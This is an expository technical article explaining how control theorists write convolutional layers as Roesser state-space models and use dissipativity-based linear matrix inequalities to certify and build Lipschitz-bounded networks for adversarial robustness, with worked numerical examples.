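# Convolutional networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds from state-space models and dissipativity

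## What a Lipschitz bound guarantees and why convolutions need their own method

A convolutional neural network passes a signal, usually an image or a time series, through a chain of learned filters. Such networks classify photographs, heart recordings and sound. After ordinary training, they tend to be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered in a way nobody would notice but that changes the predicted class. One defence is to prove a Lipschitz bound, which limits how far the output can move relative to how far the input moves.

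Since 2022 a group of control theorists, most of them in Stuttgart, Aachen and Sydney, has worked out how to obtain such bounds for convolutional networks. They treat each filter as a small dynamical system with memory and borrow inequalities from control theory that limit how much such a system can amplify a disturbance. They use these inequalities to derive formulas for filters that satisfy a chosen bound whatever values training gives to the free parameters.

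### From a bound to a certificate

Take a network $f$ that turns an input $u$ into an output vector $f(u)$. A number $\rho$ is a Lipschitz bound for $f$ if

$$\|f(u^a)-f(u^b)\|\le\rho\,\|u^a-u^b\|\quad\text{for all inputs }u^a,u^b,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The smallest such $\rho$ is the Lipschitz constant. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, which in practice means hopeless for large networks, so people look for bounds that are provably large enough and not much too large.

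A classifier outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Its margin is the gap between that score and the runner-up. If a perturbation of the input has norm at most $\varepsilon$, the vector of scores moves by at most $\rho\varepsilon$. The cheapest way to close the gap is to lower the top score and raise the runner-up by equal amounts, and a movement of length $d$ closes a gap of at most $\sqrt2\,d$ that way. So the label cannot change as long as

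$$\text{margin}>\sqrt2\,\rho\,\varepsilon.$$

Suppose the scores for one image are 5.2 for cat, 3.1 for dog and 0.4 for truck, a margin of 2.1. With $\rho=1$, the threshold at $\varepsilon=1$ is 1.41, so the label "cat" is safe, and it stays safe out to $2.1/\sqrt2\approx1.48$. With $\rho=4$, the same scores certify only a radius of 0.37. Beyond the certified radius, the label may or may not change. A perturbation of norm 1 spread evenly over a 32×32 colour image shifts each of its 3,072 values by 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1, or four to five of the 255 brightness levels.

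*Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) proved the rule for general $p$-norms, including the Euclidean norm ($p=2$). Nobody can improve the rule without knowing more about the network, because a function with the given bound can reach a tie exactly at the certified distance, as a construction in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows. With more knowledge, the rule can be refined, for example by replacing $\sqrt2\rho$ with a separate constant for each pair of classes, as *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes.

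A large margin alone does not guarantee robustness. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on Lipschitz-bounded networks, compares two classifiers on one photograph. The first, a standard ResNet-56 image network, has a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so any valid Lipschitz bound for that network is at least about 100. The second has a Lipschitz bound of 1 and a margin of only about 0.34, yet its prediction is guaranteed not to change within a radius of about 0.24. The tutorial also warns that computing a sharper bound for an already trained network seldom helps, because its training did not push the class boundary away from the data. This motivates networks that keep a bound throughout training and use a loss function that rewards large margins.

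A certificate guarantees only that a prediction is stable, so a confidently wrong prediction can be certified as easily as a correct one. Networks are therefore usually judged by certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose label provably holds at radius $\varepsilon$. The proof also needs a true upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Power iteration, a popular way to compute a matrix norm, approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives a norm that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. Rounding can also invalidate the proof. Brau and colleagues report a case in which a certifier declared a model robust on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at $\varepsilon=1.58$, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance.

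### Convolutional layers and activations

At each position of its grid, an image inside a network holds a vector of numbers, its channels. There are three at the input (red, green and blue) and often 64 or more further in. A convolutional layer computes every output vector from a small patch of input vectors, with the same weights at every position:

$$y[i_1,i_2]=b+\sum_{t_1=0}^{r}\sum_{t_2=0}^{r}K[t_1,t_2]\;u[s\,i_1-t_1,\;s\,i_2-t_2].$$

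Each $K[t_1,t_2]$ is a matrix with one row per output channel and one column per input channel, and together these matrices form the kernel. The number $r$ counts the past positions used in each direction, so the common "3×3 kernel" has $r=2$. The stride $s$ is the step between patches, and a stride of 2 halves the grid in each direction. The bias $b$ is a constant vector that cancels when one output is subtracted from another, so it does not affect Lipschitz bounds. A convolution over a time series has one index and one sum.

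Near two of the edges, the formula uses positions outside the image. Zero padding sets the values there to zero, while circular padding takes them from the opposite edge. Software usually centres the kernel on the output position, whereas the formula uses only positions at or before it. Re-indexing converts one form into the other and only shifts the output.

After the convolution, the network applies a scalar function $\sigma$ to every number. The common choices, ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) and tanh, are slope-restricted:

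$$0\le\frac{\sigma(x)-\sigma(y)}{x-y}\le1\quad\text{for all }x\ne y.$$

The upper limit makes $\sigma$ 1-Lipschitz. The lower limit, which means that $\sigma$ never decreases, also matters a good deal.

### The product bound and its slack

If layer 1 stretches differences by a factor of at most $\rho_1$ and layer 2 by at most $\rho_2$, together they stretch them by at most $\rho_1\rho_2$. For a linear layer with matrix $W$, the smallest such factor is the spectral norm $\|W\|$, its largest singular value. Slope-restricted activations contribute a factor of 1. Multiplying the spectral norms of all the linear layers therefore gives a valid bound with little computation. This bound is often very loose for deep networks because it allows for the worst case, in which each layer's most-stretched output points in the direction the next layer stretches most.

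Pauli, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LipKernel*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Two tanh neurons approximate the cosine between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$:

$$f(x)=\tanh(x+1)-\tanh(x-1)-0.5.$$

The weight matrices are $W_1=(-1,-1)^\top$ and $W_2=(-1,\;1)$, each of norm $\sqrt2$, so the product bound is 2. But when $x$ moves by $\Delta$, the output moves by $(s_1-s_2)\Delta$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are slopes of tanh. Both lie between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 1, and the network is 1-Lipschitz. The true constant is about 0.93. This argument depends on the slopes being nonnegative. If they could reach −1, their difference could reach 2, matching the product bound.

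The slack in the product bound reduces accuracy when networks are built to meet a given bound. In this example, dividing each weight matrix by $\sqrt2$ gives a product bound of 1. The output then moves by at most half of $\Delta$, but the cosine has slope 1 at the ends of the interval, so the fit in the paper is visibly worse.

There are two established ways to get a tighter bound. One is to bound the layers jointly, accounting for which directions each layer passes on to the next. The other keeps the product bound but uses orthogonal layers, which preserve the norm of every input. Because these layers stretch all directions equally, misalignment between them does not loosen the bound for the linear parts. The control-theoretic work uses the joint approach.

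### Matrix inequalities in a 2×2 case

Joint bounds come out of inequalities between matrices. A symmetric matrix $M$ is positive semidefinite, $M\succeq0$, if it has no negative eigenvalue, or equivalently if $v^\top Mv\ge0$ for every vector $v$. It is positive definite, $M\succ0$, if all eigenvalues are above zero. A Lipschitz condition on a linear layer already has this shape. Requiring $\|W\Delta u\|^2\le\rho^2\|\Delta u\|^2$ for every input change $\Delta u$ is the same as requiring

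$$\rho^2I-W^\top W\succeq0.$$

The product $W^\top W$ is inconvenient, since efficient solvers want the unknowns to enter linearly. The Schur complement removes it. For a block matrix with $C\succ0$,

$$\begin{bmatrix}A&B\\B^\top&C\end{bmatrix}\succeq0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad A-BC^{-1}B^\top\succeq0.$$

Setting $A=\rho^2I$, $B=W^\top$ and $C=I$ turns the Lipschitz condition into a statement about a larger matrix in which $W$ appears only to the first power. With a single weight $w=3$ it reads

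$$\begin{bmatrix}\rho^2&3\\3&1\end{bmatrix}\succeq0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\rho^2-9\ge0.$$

With $\rho^2=4$, the vector $v=(1,-3)$ gives $v^\top Mv=4-18+9=-5$, so $M$ is not positive semidefinite. The matrix should fail this test, because an input change of 1 produces an output change of 3, but $\rho^2=4$ allows at most 2. With $\rho^2=9$, the same vector gives zero.

A condition like this, which requires a symmetric matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns to be positive semidefinite, is called a linear matrix inequality (LMI). Minimising a linear quantity subject to LMIs is a semidefinite program (SDP), and standard software solves moderately sized SDPs to global optimality. In the example, minimising $\rho^2$ gives 9, so $\rho=3$. Activations between the layers add more unknowns to the matrices, including a positive weight for each activation's slope condition and a matrix that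 carries information about directions from layer to layer. The solver chooses all of these together, and for the cosine network the best choice gives $\rho=1$.

### What goes wrong with a convolution

A convolution is linear apart from its bias, so it can be written as a matrix, and in principle everything above applies to it. But the matrix is very large. Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018) describe its structure in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*. With $m$ channels on an $n\times n$ image, the input is a vector of $mn^2$ numbers. For 64 channels on a 32×32 image, that is 65,536 numbers, so the matrix is 65,536×65,536 and has about 4.3 billion entries.

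Almost none of this is information. A 3×3 kernel from 64 to 64 channels has 9·64·64 = 36,864 weights. A row of the big matrix has at most 576 nonzero entries, under 1% of its length, and each weight recurs up to 1,024 times, once per position. The pattern is easiest to see for a time series of length 4 with one channel and $r=1$, under zero padding (left) and circular padding (right):

$$\begin{bmatrix}K[0]&0&0&0\\K[1]&K[0]&0&0\\0&K[1]&K[0]&0\\0&0&K[1]&K[0]\end{bmatrix}\qquad\begin{bmatrix}K[0]&0&0&K[1]\\K[1]&K[0]&0&0\\0&K[1]&K[0]&0\\0&0&K[1]&K[0]\end{bmatrix}$$

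The matrix on the left is a Toeplitz matrix because its diagonals are constant. The one on the right is a circulant matrix, in which every row is a cyclic shift of the row above. For images, these patterns are nested, with one level for each direction.

In this form, even computing the norm of a single layer with a direct singular value decomposition takes on the order of $(mn^2)^3$ steps, according to Sedghi and colleagues, which here is nearly $3\cdot10^{14}$. Bounding several layers jointly is harder still, because the large matrix is then part of an LMI. LipSDP, the semidefinite program that Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019 for fully connected networks, can handle a convolution only in this unrolled form, and its per-neuron version needs one slope weight for every channel at every position. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann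 and colleagues, 2022) splits LipSDP's one large constraint into an equivalent set of smaller ones, with no loss of accuracy. This helps mainly with deep networks and doesn't remove the repetition inside each convolution. A bound computed from the unrolled form also holds for only one image size, although the same kernel can run on images of any size.

The Fourier transform is one way around this obstacle. It turns the circulant matrix of the example into 1,024 separate complex matrices of size 64×64, one per frequency. Computing all the singular values then takes around $3\cdot10^8$ steps, about a million times fewer than for the full matrix. The method requires circular padding. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) points out that the diagonalisation fails for the Toeplitz matrices that zero padding produces. Layers built at each frequency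 are also tied to a fixed input size.

The other way is to use a state-space model, which describes the layer one position at a time, with a memory vector holding the information needed for later positions. For the 64-channel layer, this vector has 256 entries regardless of image size. Zero padding requires nothing extra, since it means that the vector starts at zero.

Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2022), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks*, first applied the state-space approach to time series, using one LMI per layer to bound the Lipschitz constant of an already trained network. Gramlich, Pauli and colleagues (2023), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as 2-D systems*, extended the description to images with the Roesser model, which keeps one memory for each direction. In the same month, Pauli, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Lipschitz-bounded 1D convolutional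 neural networks using the Cayley transform*, moved from checking networks to building them, with a formula for one-dimensional layers that satisfy the LMIs for every choice of the free parameters. Two 2024 papers prepared the same step for images. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *State space representations of the Roesser type for convolutional layers*, wrote out the system matrices explicitly, including for strided convolutions, and Pauli, Allgöwer and Gramlich (2024) extended the layer-by-layer analysis to more general architectures. LipKernel, by Pauli and colleagues, then gave a formula for building layers with two-dimensional kernels. These layers run as ordinary convolutions after training.

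## Writing a convolution as a state-space system

At each position of a signal, a state-space model reads the current input, produces the current output and updates its memory vector, the state. For a convolution over a time series with stride 1, the model is

$$x[i+1]=Ax[i]+Bu[i],\qquad y[i]=Cx[i]+Du[i]+b,\qquad x[0]=0.$$

A realization of a kernel is a set of four matrices $(A,B,C,D)$ that reproduces it. The same layer has many realizations, which differ in the size of the state. That size matters because the LMIs contain unknown matrices as large as the state.

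### A time series: the state as a shift register

The simplest realization keeps the last $r$ inputs, oldest first. At each step every entry moves up one place, the oldest drops out, and the current input enters at the bottom. Engineers call such a memory a shift register. For a kernel with three entries, so $r=2$, the state is $x[i]=(u[i-2],u[i-1])$ and the matrices are

$$A=\begin{bmatrix}0&I\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\quad B=\begin{bmatrix}0\\I\end{bmatrix},\quad C=\begin{bmatrix}K[2]&K[1]\end{bmatrix},\quad D=K[0],$$

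where $I$ is the identity matrix with one row per input channel. $A$ and $B$ only move data around and stay the same whatever the layer learns. All the weights sit in $C$ and $D$. Pauli and colleagues used this form in their 2022 paper on time series.

Take one channel, the kernel $K[0]=1$, $K[1]=2$, $K[2]=3$, no bias, and the signal $4,0,-1,2$ followed by zeros:

| $i$ | State $x[i]$ | Input $u[i]$ | Output $3x_1+2x_2+u$ |
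|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | (0, 4) | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | (4, 0) | −1 | 11 |
| 3 | (0, −1) | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | (−1, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | (2, 0) | 0 | 6 |

The state is zero again after position 5, and so is every later output. The convolution sum gives the same six numbers. At $i=2$, for example, it is $1\cdot(-1)+2\cdot0+3\cdot4=11$.

If the input is 1 followed by zeros, the output is the kernel, first $D=K[0]$, then $CB=K[1]$, then $CAB=K[2]$. Every later output is zero because $A^2=0$. For any $r$, $K[t]=CA^{t-1}B$ when $1\le t\le r$.

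The state has $r\,c_{\text{in}}$ entries, where $c_{\text{in}}$ is the number of input channels. With 64 channels and $r=2$, it has 128 entries whether the signal has 100 samples or a million. Pauli and colleagues note in their 2023 paper on one-dimensional layers that the model can also process infinitely long signals.

Any invertible matrix $E$ gives another realization, $(EAE^{-1},EB,CE^{-1},D)$, with the same outputs and the same number of states. In one dimension, a realization is minimal, meaning that none has fewer states, if and only if it is controllable (inputs can drive the state to any value) and observable (different states eventually produce different outputs). The shift register is always controllable, since its state is a list of inputs. It is observable if and only if $K[r]$ has full column rank, which is impossible when the layer has more input than output channels.

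In that case a different bookkeeping saves states. Instead of keeping old inputs and weighting them later, the model can weight each input at once and store the unfinished outputs:

$$A=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\I&0\end{bmatrix},\quad B=\begin{bmatrix}K[2]\\K[1]\end{bmatrix},\quad C=\begin{bmatrix}0&I\end{bmatrix},\quad D=K[0].$$

In the example, the state after the first input, 4, is $(12,8)$. That input contributes 8 to the next output and 12 to the one after. Here $I$ has one row per output channel, so the state has $r\,c_{\text{out}}$ entries. The two-dimensional model uses both kinds of state.

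### An image: one state for each direction

Let $i_1$ count rows from the top of an image and $i_2$ count columns from the left. A pixel has no single predecessor, since there is one pixel above it and one to its left. The Roesser model, which Robert Roesser proposed for image processing in 1975, therefore updates its two states separately:

$$\begin{aligned}x_1[i_1+1,i_2]&=A_{11}x_1+A_{12}x_2+B_1u,\\x_2[i_1,i_2+1]&=A_{21}x_1+A_{22}x_2+B_2u,\\y&=C_1x_1+C_2x_2+Du+b.\end{aligned}$$

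A signal written without an index denotes its value at pixel $[i_1,i_2]$. The matrix $A$ consists of the blocks $A_{11}$ to $A_{22}$, $B$ has $B_1$ above $B_2$, and $C$ has $C_1$ to the left of $C_2$.

The state $x_1$ travels down to the next row and $x_2$ travels right to the next column. Gramlich and colleagues showed in 2023 that every convolutional layer has such a model, but their proof relies on a general theorem about rational functions and does not construct the matrices. Pauli and colleagues gave the matrices explicitly in their 2024 paper on Roesser models. Varoufakis and co-authors had given essentially the same matrices in 1987 for one input and one output channel.

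In this realization, $x_2$ is a shift register holding the last $r_2$ pixels of the current row. Together with the current pixel, it supplies every pixel of this row that the kernel covers. From these the model forms $r_1+1$ weighted sums, one for each row of the kernel. The sum for kernel row 0 goes straight into the current output. The others belong to outputs further down, so the model adds them to the unfinished outputs in $x_1$, which then move down one row. For a 3×3 kernel, the matrices are

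$$A=\left[\begin{array}{cc|cc}0&0&K[2,2]&K[2,1]\\I&0&K[1,2]&K[1,1]\\\hline0&0&0&I\\0&0&0&0\end{array}\right],\quad B=\left[\begin{array}{c}K[2,0]\\K[1,0]\\\hline0\\I\end{array}\right],$$

$$C=\left[\begin{array}{cc|cc}0&I&K[0,2]&K[0,1]\end{array}\right],\quad D=K[0,0].$$

The lines separate $x_1$ from $x_2$. The nine kernel matrices fall into four groups:

| Block | Kernel entries | Acts on | Contributes to |
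|---|---|---|---|
| $D$ | $K[0,0]$ | current pixel | current output |
| $C_2$ | $K[0,2],K[0,1]$ | earlier pixels in the row | current output |
| $B_1$ | $K[2,0],K[1,0]$ | current pixel | outputs in the next two rows |
| $A_{12}$ | $K[2,2],K[2,1],K[1,2],K[1,1]$ | earlier pixels in the row | outputs in the next two rows |

For any kernel size, the block matrix $\begin{bmatrix}A_{12}&B_1\\C_2&D\end{bmatrix}$ is the kernel in reverse order, from $K[r_1,r_2]$ at the top left to $K[0,0]$ at the bottom right, and no other part of the model depends on the weights.

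The lower left block $A_{21}$ is zero because $x_2$ collects raw pixels and does not depend on the unfinished outputs in $x_1$. Data flows only from $x_2$ to $x_1$, which shortens the transfer-function calculation below and later makes it possible to construct two-dimensional layers by formula.

To trace one output pixel, take a single channel and, with $t_1$ and $i_1$ running down and $t_2$ and $i_2$ running across,

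$$K=\begin{bmatrix}1&2&0\\0&1&-1\\3&0&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad u=\begin{bmatrix}1&0&2\\0&1&1\\2&1&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

The output $y[2,2]$ depends on all nine pixels, and the model assembles it on its way down the last column.

At pixel $[0,2]$, the row register holds $x_2=(1,0)$, the current pixel is 2 and $x_1$ is zero. The next $x_1$ has first entry $K[2,2]\cdot1+K[2,1]\cdot0+K[2,0]\cdot2=7$ and second entry $K[1,2]\cdot1+K[1,1]\cdot0+K[1,0]\cdot2=-1$.

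At pixel $[1,2]$, $x_2=(0,1)$ and the current pixel has value 1. The model adds the $-1$ to this pixel's output. It moves the 7 into the second entry and adds this row's contribution, $K[1,2]\cdot0+K[1,1]\cdot1+K[1,0]\cdot1=1$, to get 8. The first entry becomes 3, the first part of an output one row below the picture.

At pixel $[2,2]$, $x_2=(2,1)$ and the current pixel is 0. The output is $8+K[0,2]\cdot2+K[0,1]\cdot1+K[0,0]\cdot0=10$. Directly, the three rows of the picture contribute $7+1+2=10$.

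### Why the matrices reproduce every kernel

The general proof by Pauli and colleagues compares transfer functions. A transfer function describes a linear system by giving each delay a symbol: one step down multiplies a signal by $z_1^{-1}$, and one step to the right multiplies it by $z_2^{-1}$. Two systems that start from zero states and have the same transfer function give the same output for every input. (The bias is a constant that both sides share.) For the convolution, the transfer function can be read off its definition:

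$$G(z_1,z_2)=\sum_{t_1,t_2}K[t_1,t_2]\,z_1^{-t_1}z_2^{-t_2},$$

where the sum runs over all kernel entries.

For the Roesser model it is $C\left(\begin{bmatrix}z_1I&0\\0&z_2I\end{bmatrix}-A\right)^{-1}B+D$. Since $A_{21}=0$, the matrix to invert is block triangular, and the expression splits into four terms:

$$D+C_2(z_2I-A_{22})^{-1}B_2+C_1(z_1I-A_{11})^{-1}B_1+C_1(z_1I-A_{11})^{-1}A_{12}(z_2I-A_{22})^{-1}B_2.$$

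The two inverses are simple because $A_{11}$ and $A_{22}$ are shift matrices. The product $(z_2I-A_{22})^{-1}B_2$ is a column of delays, from $z_2^{-r_2}I$ down to $z_2^{-1}I$, and $C_1(z_1I-A_{11})^{-1}$ is a row of delays, from $z_1^{-r_1}I$ to $z_1^{-1}I$. After substitution, the four terms give $K[0,0]$, the rest of kernel row 0, the rest of kernel column 0, and the entries with both indices at least 1, which sum to $G$.

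### How many states the layer needs

The state $x_1$ has $c_{\text{out}}r_1$ entries and $x_2$ has $c_{\text{in}}r_2$, so the total is

$$n=c_{\text{out}}\,r_1+c_{\text{in}}\,r_2.$$

For the 3×3 kernel with 64 channels, this gives $64\cdot2+64\cdot2=256$ states at one pixel. Running the recursion row by row would take more memory, since every column has its own $x_1$. But the layer doesn't have to be run this way. For LipKernel, Pauli and colleagues read the kernel off the matrices after training.

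When the layer has equal numbers of input and output channels and $K[r_1,r_2]$ has full rank, no Roesser realization has fewer states. A square matrix with random entries has full rank with probability 1, so an ordinary trained layer should nearly always meet the rank condition.

The proof merges the two directions into one. In any Roesser realization, setting $z_1=z_2=1$ in the series expansion of the transfer function gives

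$$CA^kB=\sum_{t_1+t_2=k+1}K[t_1,t_2].$$

At $k=r_1+r_2-1$, only $K[r_1,r_2]$ remains on the right-hand side, and for larger $k$ the sum is empty. Stacking $C,CA,CA^2,\dots$ and multiplying by the row $[A^{r_1+r_2-1}B\;\cdots\;AB\;\,B]$ gives a block triangular matrix with $r_1+r_2$ copies of $K[r_1,r_2]$ on its diagonal. Its rank is therefore $c_{\text{in}}(r_1+r_2)$, so $A$ must have at least that many rows. In the 64-channel example, the diagonal has four invertible 64×64 blocks, so the system needs at least 256 states.

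When the input and output channel numbers differ, the realization is no longer guaranteed to be minimal. The same argument shows only that at least $(r_1+r_2)$ times the rank of $K[r_1,r_2]$ states are necessary. For a first layer that turns 3 colour channels into 64 with a 3×3 kernel, this lower bound is 12, while the formula gives $128+6=134$ states. Pauli and colleagues leave finding the smallest realization for general channel numbers as an open problem.

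The two directions can also be swapped, so that raw pixels run down the columns and unfinished outputs run along the rows. The number of states is then $c_{\text{in}}r_1+c_{\text{out}}r_2$. The swap does not change this number for a square kernel, but for a kernel of 3 rows and 5 columns on the same colour image it gives 262 states instead of 140.

### Other realizations of the same layer

Gramlich and colleagues had started with a more obvious choice, in which both states list past pixels. For a square kernel, $x_1$ holds the pixels the kernel covers in the $r$ rows above, and $x_2$ holds those it covers in the $r$ columns to the left. Each list has $r(r+1)$ pixels, so there are $2c_{\text{in}}r(r+1)$ states in total, or 768 in the 64-channel example, compared with 256. The two lists share $r^2$ pixels. Because the two copies of a shared pixel can never disagree, the realization is not controllable.

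However, the size of the "redundant" form depends on the number of input channels but not output channels. For the layer from 3 to 64 channels, it needs 36 states, compared with 134 for the 2024 paper's formula, so that formula is not minimal there.

For smaller models, Gramlich and colleagues recommended passing the transfer function to a robust-control toolbox, which searches symbolically for a compact realization. This works for small kernels, but Pauli and colleagues report that it takes a lot of computation and does not scale to the layers of current networks. Their explicit formula needs no search because it only places the kernel entries in a matrix.

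The main alternative to Roesser's form comes from Ettore Fornasini and Giovanni Marchesini. Their model has one state vector per pixel and computes it from the vectors above and to the left:

$$x[i_1+1,i_2+1]=F_1x[i_1,i_2+1]+F_2x[i_1+1,i_2]+G_1u[i_1,i_2+1]+G_2u[i_1+1,i_2].$$

Roesser's model takes this form when its two states are stacked into one vector. $F_1$ then has $A_{11}$ and $A_{12}$ in its upper half, $F_2$ has $A_{21}$ and $A_{22}$ in its lower half, and all other entries are zero. Both forms can express the same layers, but the LMIs may give different Lipschitz bounds for different realizations of the same layer.

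### Stride, dilation and more dimensions

With a stride of 2, the image has to move by two pixels for the output to move by one, so the recursion cannot run pixel by pixel. Pauli and colleagues therefore cut the image into patches of $s_1\times s_2$ pixels, stack each patch into one input vector and write a stride-one model for the patches. Stacking only rearranges the numbers, which preserves the norm, so it does not affect a Lipschitz bound.

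Take a 3×3 kernel with stride 2 in both directions, and stack each patch in the order

$$\tilde u[i_1,i_2]=\big(u[2i_1,2i_2],\;u[2i_1,2i_2+1],\;u[2i_1+1,2i_2],\;u[2i_1+1,2i_2+1]\big).$$

The matrices are

$$A=\left[\begin{array}{c|cc}0&0&K[2,2]\\\hline0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{array}\right],\quad B=\left[\begin{array}{cccc}0&0&K[2,1]&K[2,0]\\\hline0&I&0&0\\0&0&0&I\end{array}\right],$$

$$C=\left[\begin{array}{c|cc}I&K[1,2]&K[0,2]\end{array}\right],\quad D=\begin{bmatrix}K[1,1]&K[1,0]&K[0,1]&K[0,0]\end{bmatrix}.$$

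The kernel is 3×3, and the current patch covers a 2×2 part of it. $D$ weights the four pixels of the patch. The state $x_2$ holds the right column of the patch to the left, which $C_2$ weights. The top row of the kernel's window lies above the current patch, and $x_1$ already holds its weighted sum. The system has $c_{\text{out}}+2c_{\text{in}}$ states, or 192 with 64 input and 64 output channels, which is fewer than without the stride.

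In general, $x_1$ needs $c_{\text{out}}\lceil(r_1-s_1+1)/s_1\rceil$ entries and $x_2$ needs $c_{\text{in}}s_1(r_2-s_2+1)$. If the stride equals the kernel's width, $s=r+1$, both counts are zero. The windows then don't overlap, and the layer is a fully connected layer applied to each patch separately.

The matrices are for the pixel order given above, but the paper lists the two middle pixels in the opposite order. The matrices also place the newest pixel of the window at $[2i_1+1,2i_2+1]$, while the usual formula for a strided convolution places it at $[2i_1,2i_2]$. Shifting the image by one pixel in each direction converts one convention into the other.

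A dilated convolution, which skips pixels between the ones it reads, can be written in state-space form as an ordinary convolution with a larger kernel that has zeros in the gaps. A 3×3 kernel with one skipped pixel between entries becomes a 5×5 kernel with nine nonzero matrices out of 25. With 64 channels, the state grows from 256 to 512 entries.

Videos and medical scans need three or more directions. The construction extends to them by keeping unfinished outputs along one direction and raw inputs along all the others. The raw inputs now fill a slab instead of a strip, so the count rises faster:

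$$n=c_{\text{out}}r_1+c_{\text{in}}r_2(r_3+1)+c_{\text{in}}r_3$$

for a three-dimensional kernel. With 64 channels and a 3×3×3 kernel that is 640. The paper's general formula has $r_2r_3$ in the middle term, but its own 2×2×2 example has twice as many middle states as that, in line with the count given here.

### The starting corner and common mistakes

An image, unlike a time series, has no natural direction, so the recursion can start at any of the four corners, though it usually starts at the upper left. Reversing the recursion along an axis also reverses the kernel along that axis, and the full-rank condition in the minimality theorem then applies to a different entry than $K[r_1,r_2]$.

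Most errors in setting up the matrices come from indexing and from the edges.

- The two early papers on time series write $\ell$ for the kernel's width and count $(\ell-1)c_{\text{in}}$ states, while the later ones use $r=\ell-1$ and sometimes call it the kernel size. Inserting 3 instead of 2 for a 3×3 kernel with 64 channels gives 384 states instead of 256.

- The abstract of the 2024 Roesser paper gives the state count as $c_{\text{in}}r_1+c_{\text{out}}r_2$. The matrices in its Theorem 1 have $c_{\text{out}}r_1+c_{\text{in}}r_2$.

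- The state-space model delivers the outputs of a centred kernel $r/2$ positions late, because it cannot use inputs that have not yet arrived. In the time-series example, a centred layer that keeps the signal's length returns 8, 11, 0, 1, which are the model's outputs at positions 1 to 4.

- Libraries such as PyTorch also store the kernel in reverse, with the first stored weight acting on the earliest pixel. That first weight is $K[r_1,r_2]$. The stored array is therefore already in the order of the block matrix $\begin{bmatrix}A_{12}&B_1\\C_2&D\end{bmatrix}$, and flipping it again gives the wrong layer.

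- The zero starting values belong to whole edges: $x_1[0,i_2]=0$ in every column and $x_2[i_1,0]=0$ in every row. Setting $x_1$ to zero down the left edge as well, as the lemma of Gramlich and colleagues literally reads, would delete the contributions of the first column to the rows below. Carrying $x_2$ over from the end of one row to the start of the next would join the right edge of the picture to the left.

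- The model's output extends beyond the picture, as with the 1 and the 6 at the end of the time-series example. A layer with less padding keeps only part of it. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, use this to cover every kind of zero padding at once: dropping outputs can only shrink the norm of the output difference, so a bound for the full output also holds for any part of it.

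## Certifying a trained network layer by layer

Once every convolution of a trained network is in state-space form, an energy balance gives a Lipschitz bound. For two network inputs $u^a$ and $u^b$, let $\Delta$ denote the difference between the two runs at any point in the network, so that $\Delta u=u^a-u^b$. The differences obey the same recursion as the signals, without the biases, and their energy is a weighted sum of their squares. If each layer gives out at most as much energy as it takes in, so does the whole network. With suitable weights at the network's input and output, this energy inequality is a Lipschitz bound.

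### Storage functions and supply rates

For a time series, the balance of one layer uses three positive definite matrices. $X_-$ weights the input differences, $X$ weights the output differences and $P$ weights the state. The layer shares $X_-$ with the layer before it and $X$ with the layer after it. These two are the gain matrices. The supply rate

$$s(\Delta u,\Delta y)=\Delta u^\top X_-\Delta u-\Delta y^\top X\Delta y$$

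is the energy that enters the layer at one position minus the energy that leaves it there. It can be negative at a single position, since a filter goes on producing output for $r$ steps after its input has ended. The storage function $V(\Delta x)=\Delta x^\top P\Delta x$ accounts for the energy that the state holds in the meantime. The layer satisfies the dissipation inequality if, at every step,

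$$V(\Delta x[i+1])\le V(\Delta x[i])+s(\Delta u[i],\Delta y[i]).$$

Adding this up over the first $N$ steps cancels all the stored energies except the first and the last:

$$V(\Delta x[N])-V(\Delta x[0])\le\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}s(\Delta u[i],\Delta y[i]).$$

Both runs start from a zero state, so $V(\Delta x[0])=0$. Since $V(\Delta x[N])$ is never negative, the total supply is at least zero. A layer is incrementally dissipative with respect to $s$ if this holds for any two inputs and any $N$. With $X_-=\rho^2I$ and $X=I$, incremental dissipativity is the Lipschitz condition. Other gain matrices allow a layer to amplify some combinations of channels as long as it damps others.

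In an image, energy travels down and to the right, and each state of the Roesser model gets its own storage function, $V_1$ with matrix $P_1$ for $x_1$ and $V_2$ with matrix $P_2$ for $x_2$. Gramlich and colleagues use the inequality

$$V_1(\Delta x_1[i_1+1,i_2])+V_2(\Delta x_2[i_1,i_2+1])\le V_1(\Delta x_1[i_1,i_2])+V_2(\Delta x_2[i_1,i_2])+s(\Delta u[i_1,i_2],\Delta y[i_1,i_2]).$$

The energy that a pixel passes to its lower and right neighbours is at most what it received from above and from the left, plus the supply. Summing over $N_1$ rows and $N_2$ columns cancels everything that neighbours exchange inside the picture. Nothing enters at the top and left edges, where the states are zero, so what remains is the energy that crosses the other two:

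$$\sum_{i_2=0}^{N_2-1}V_1(\Delta x_1[N_1,i_2])+\sum_{i_1=0}^{N_1-1}V_2(\Delta x_2[i_1,N_2])\le\sum_{i_1=0}^{N_1-1}\sum_{i_2=0}^{N_2-1}s(\Delta u[i_1,i_2],\Delta y[i_1,i_2]).$$

The left side is again nonnegative, so the total supply is too. Circular padding also works, although the states then don't start at zero. Each state leaves one edge and re-enters at the opposite one, so the two edge terms cancel.

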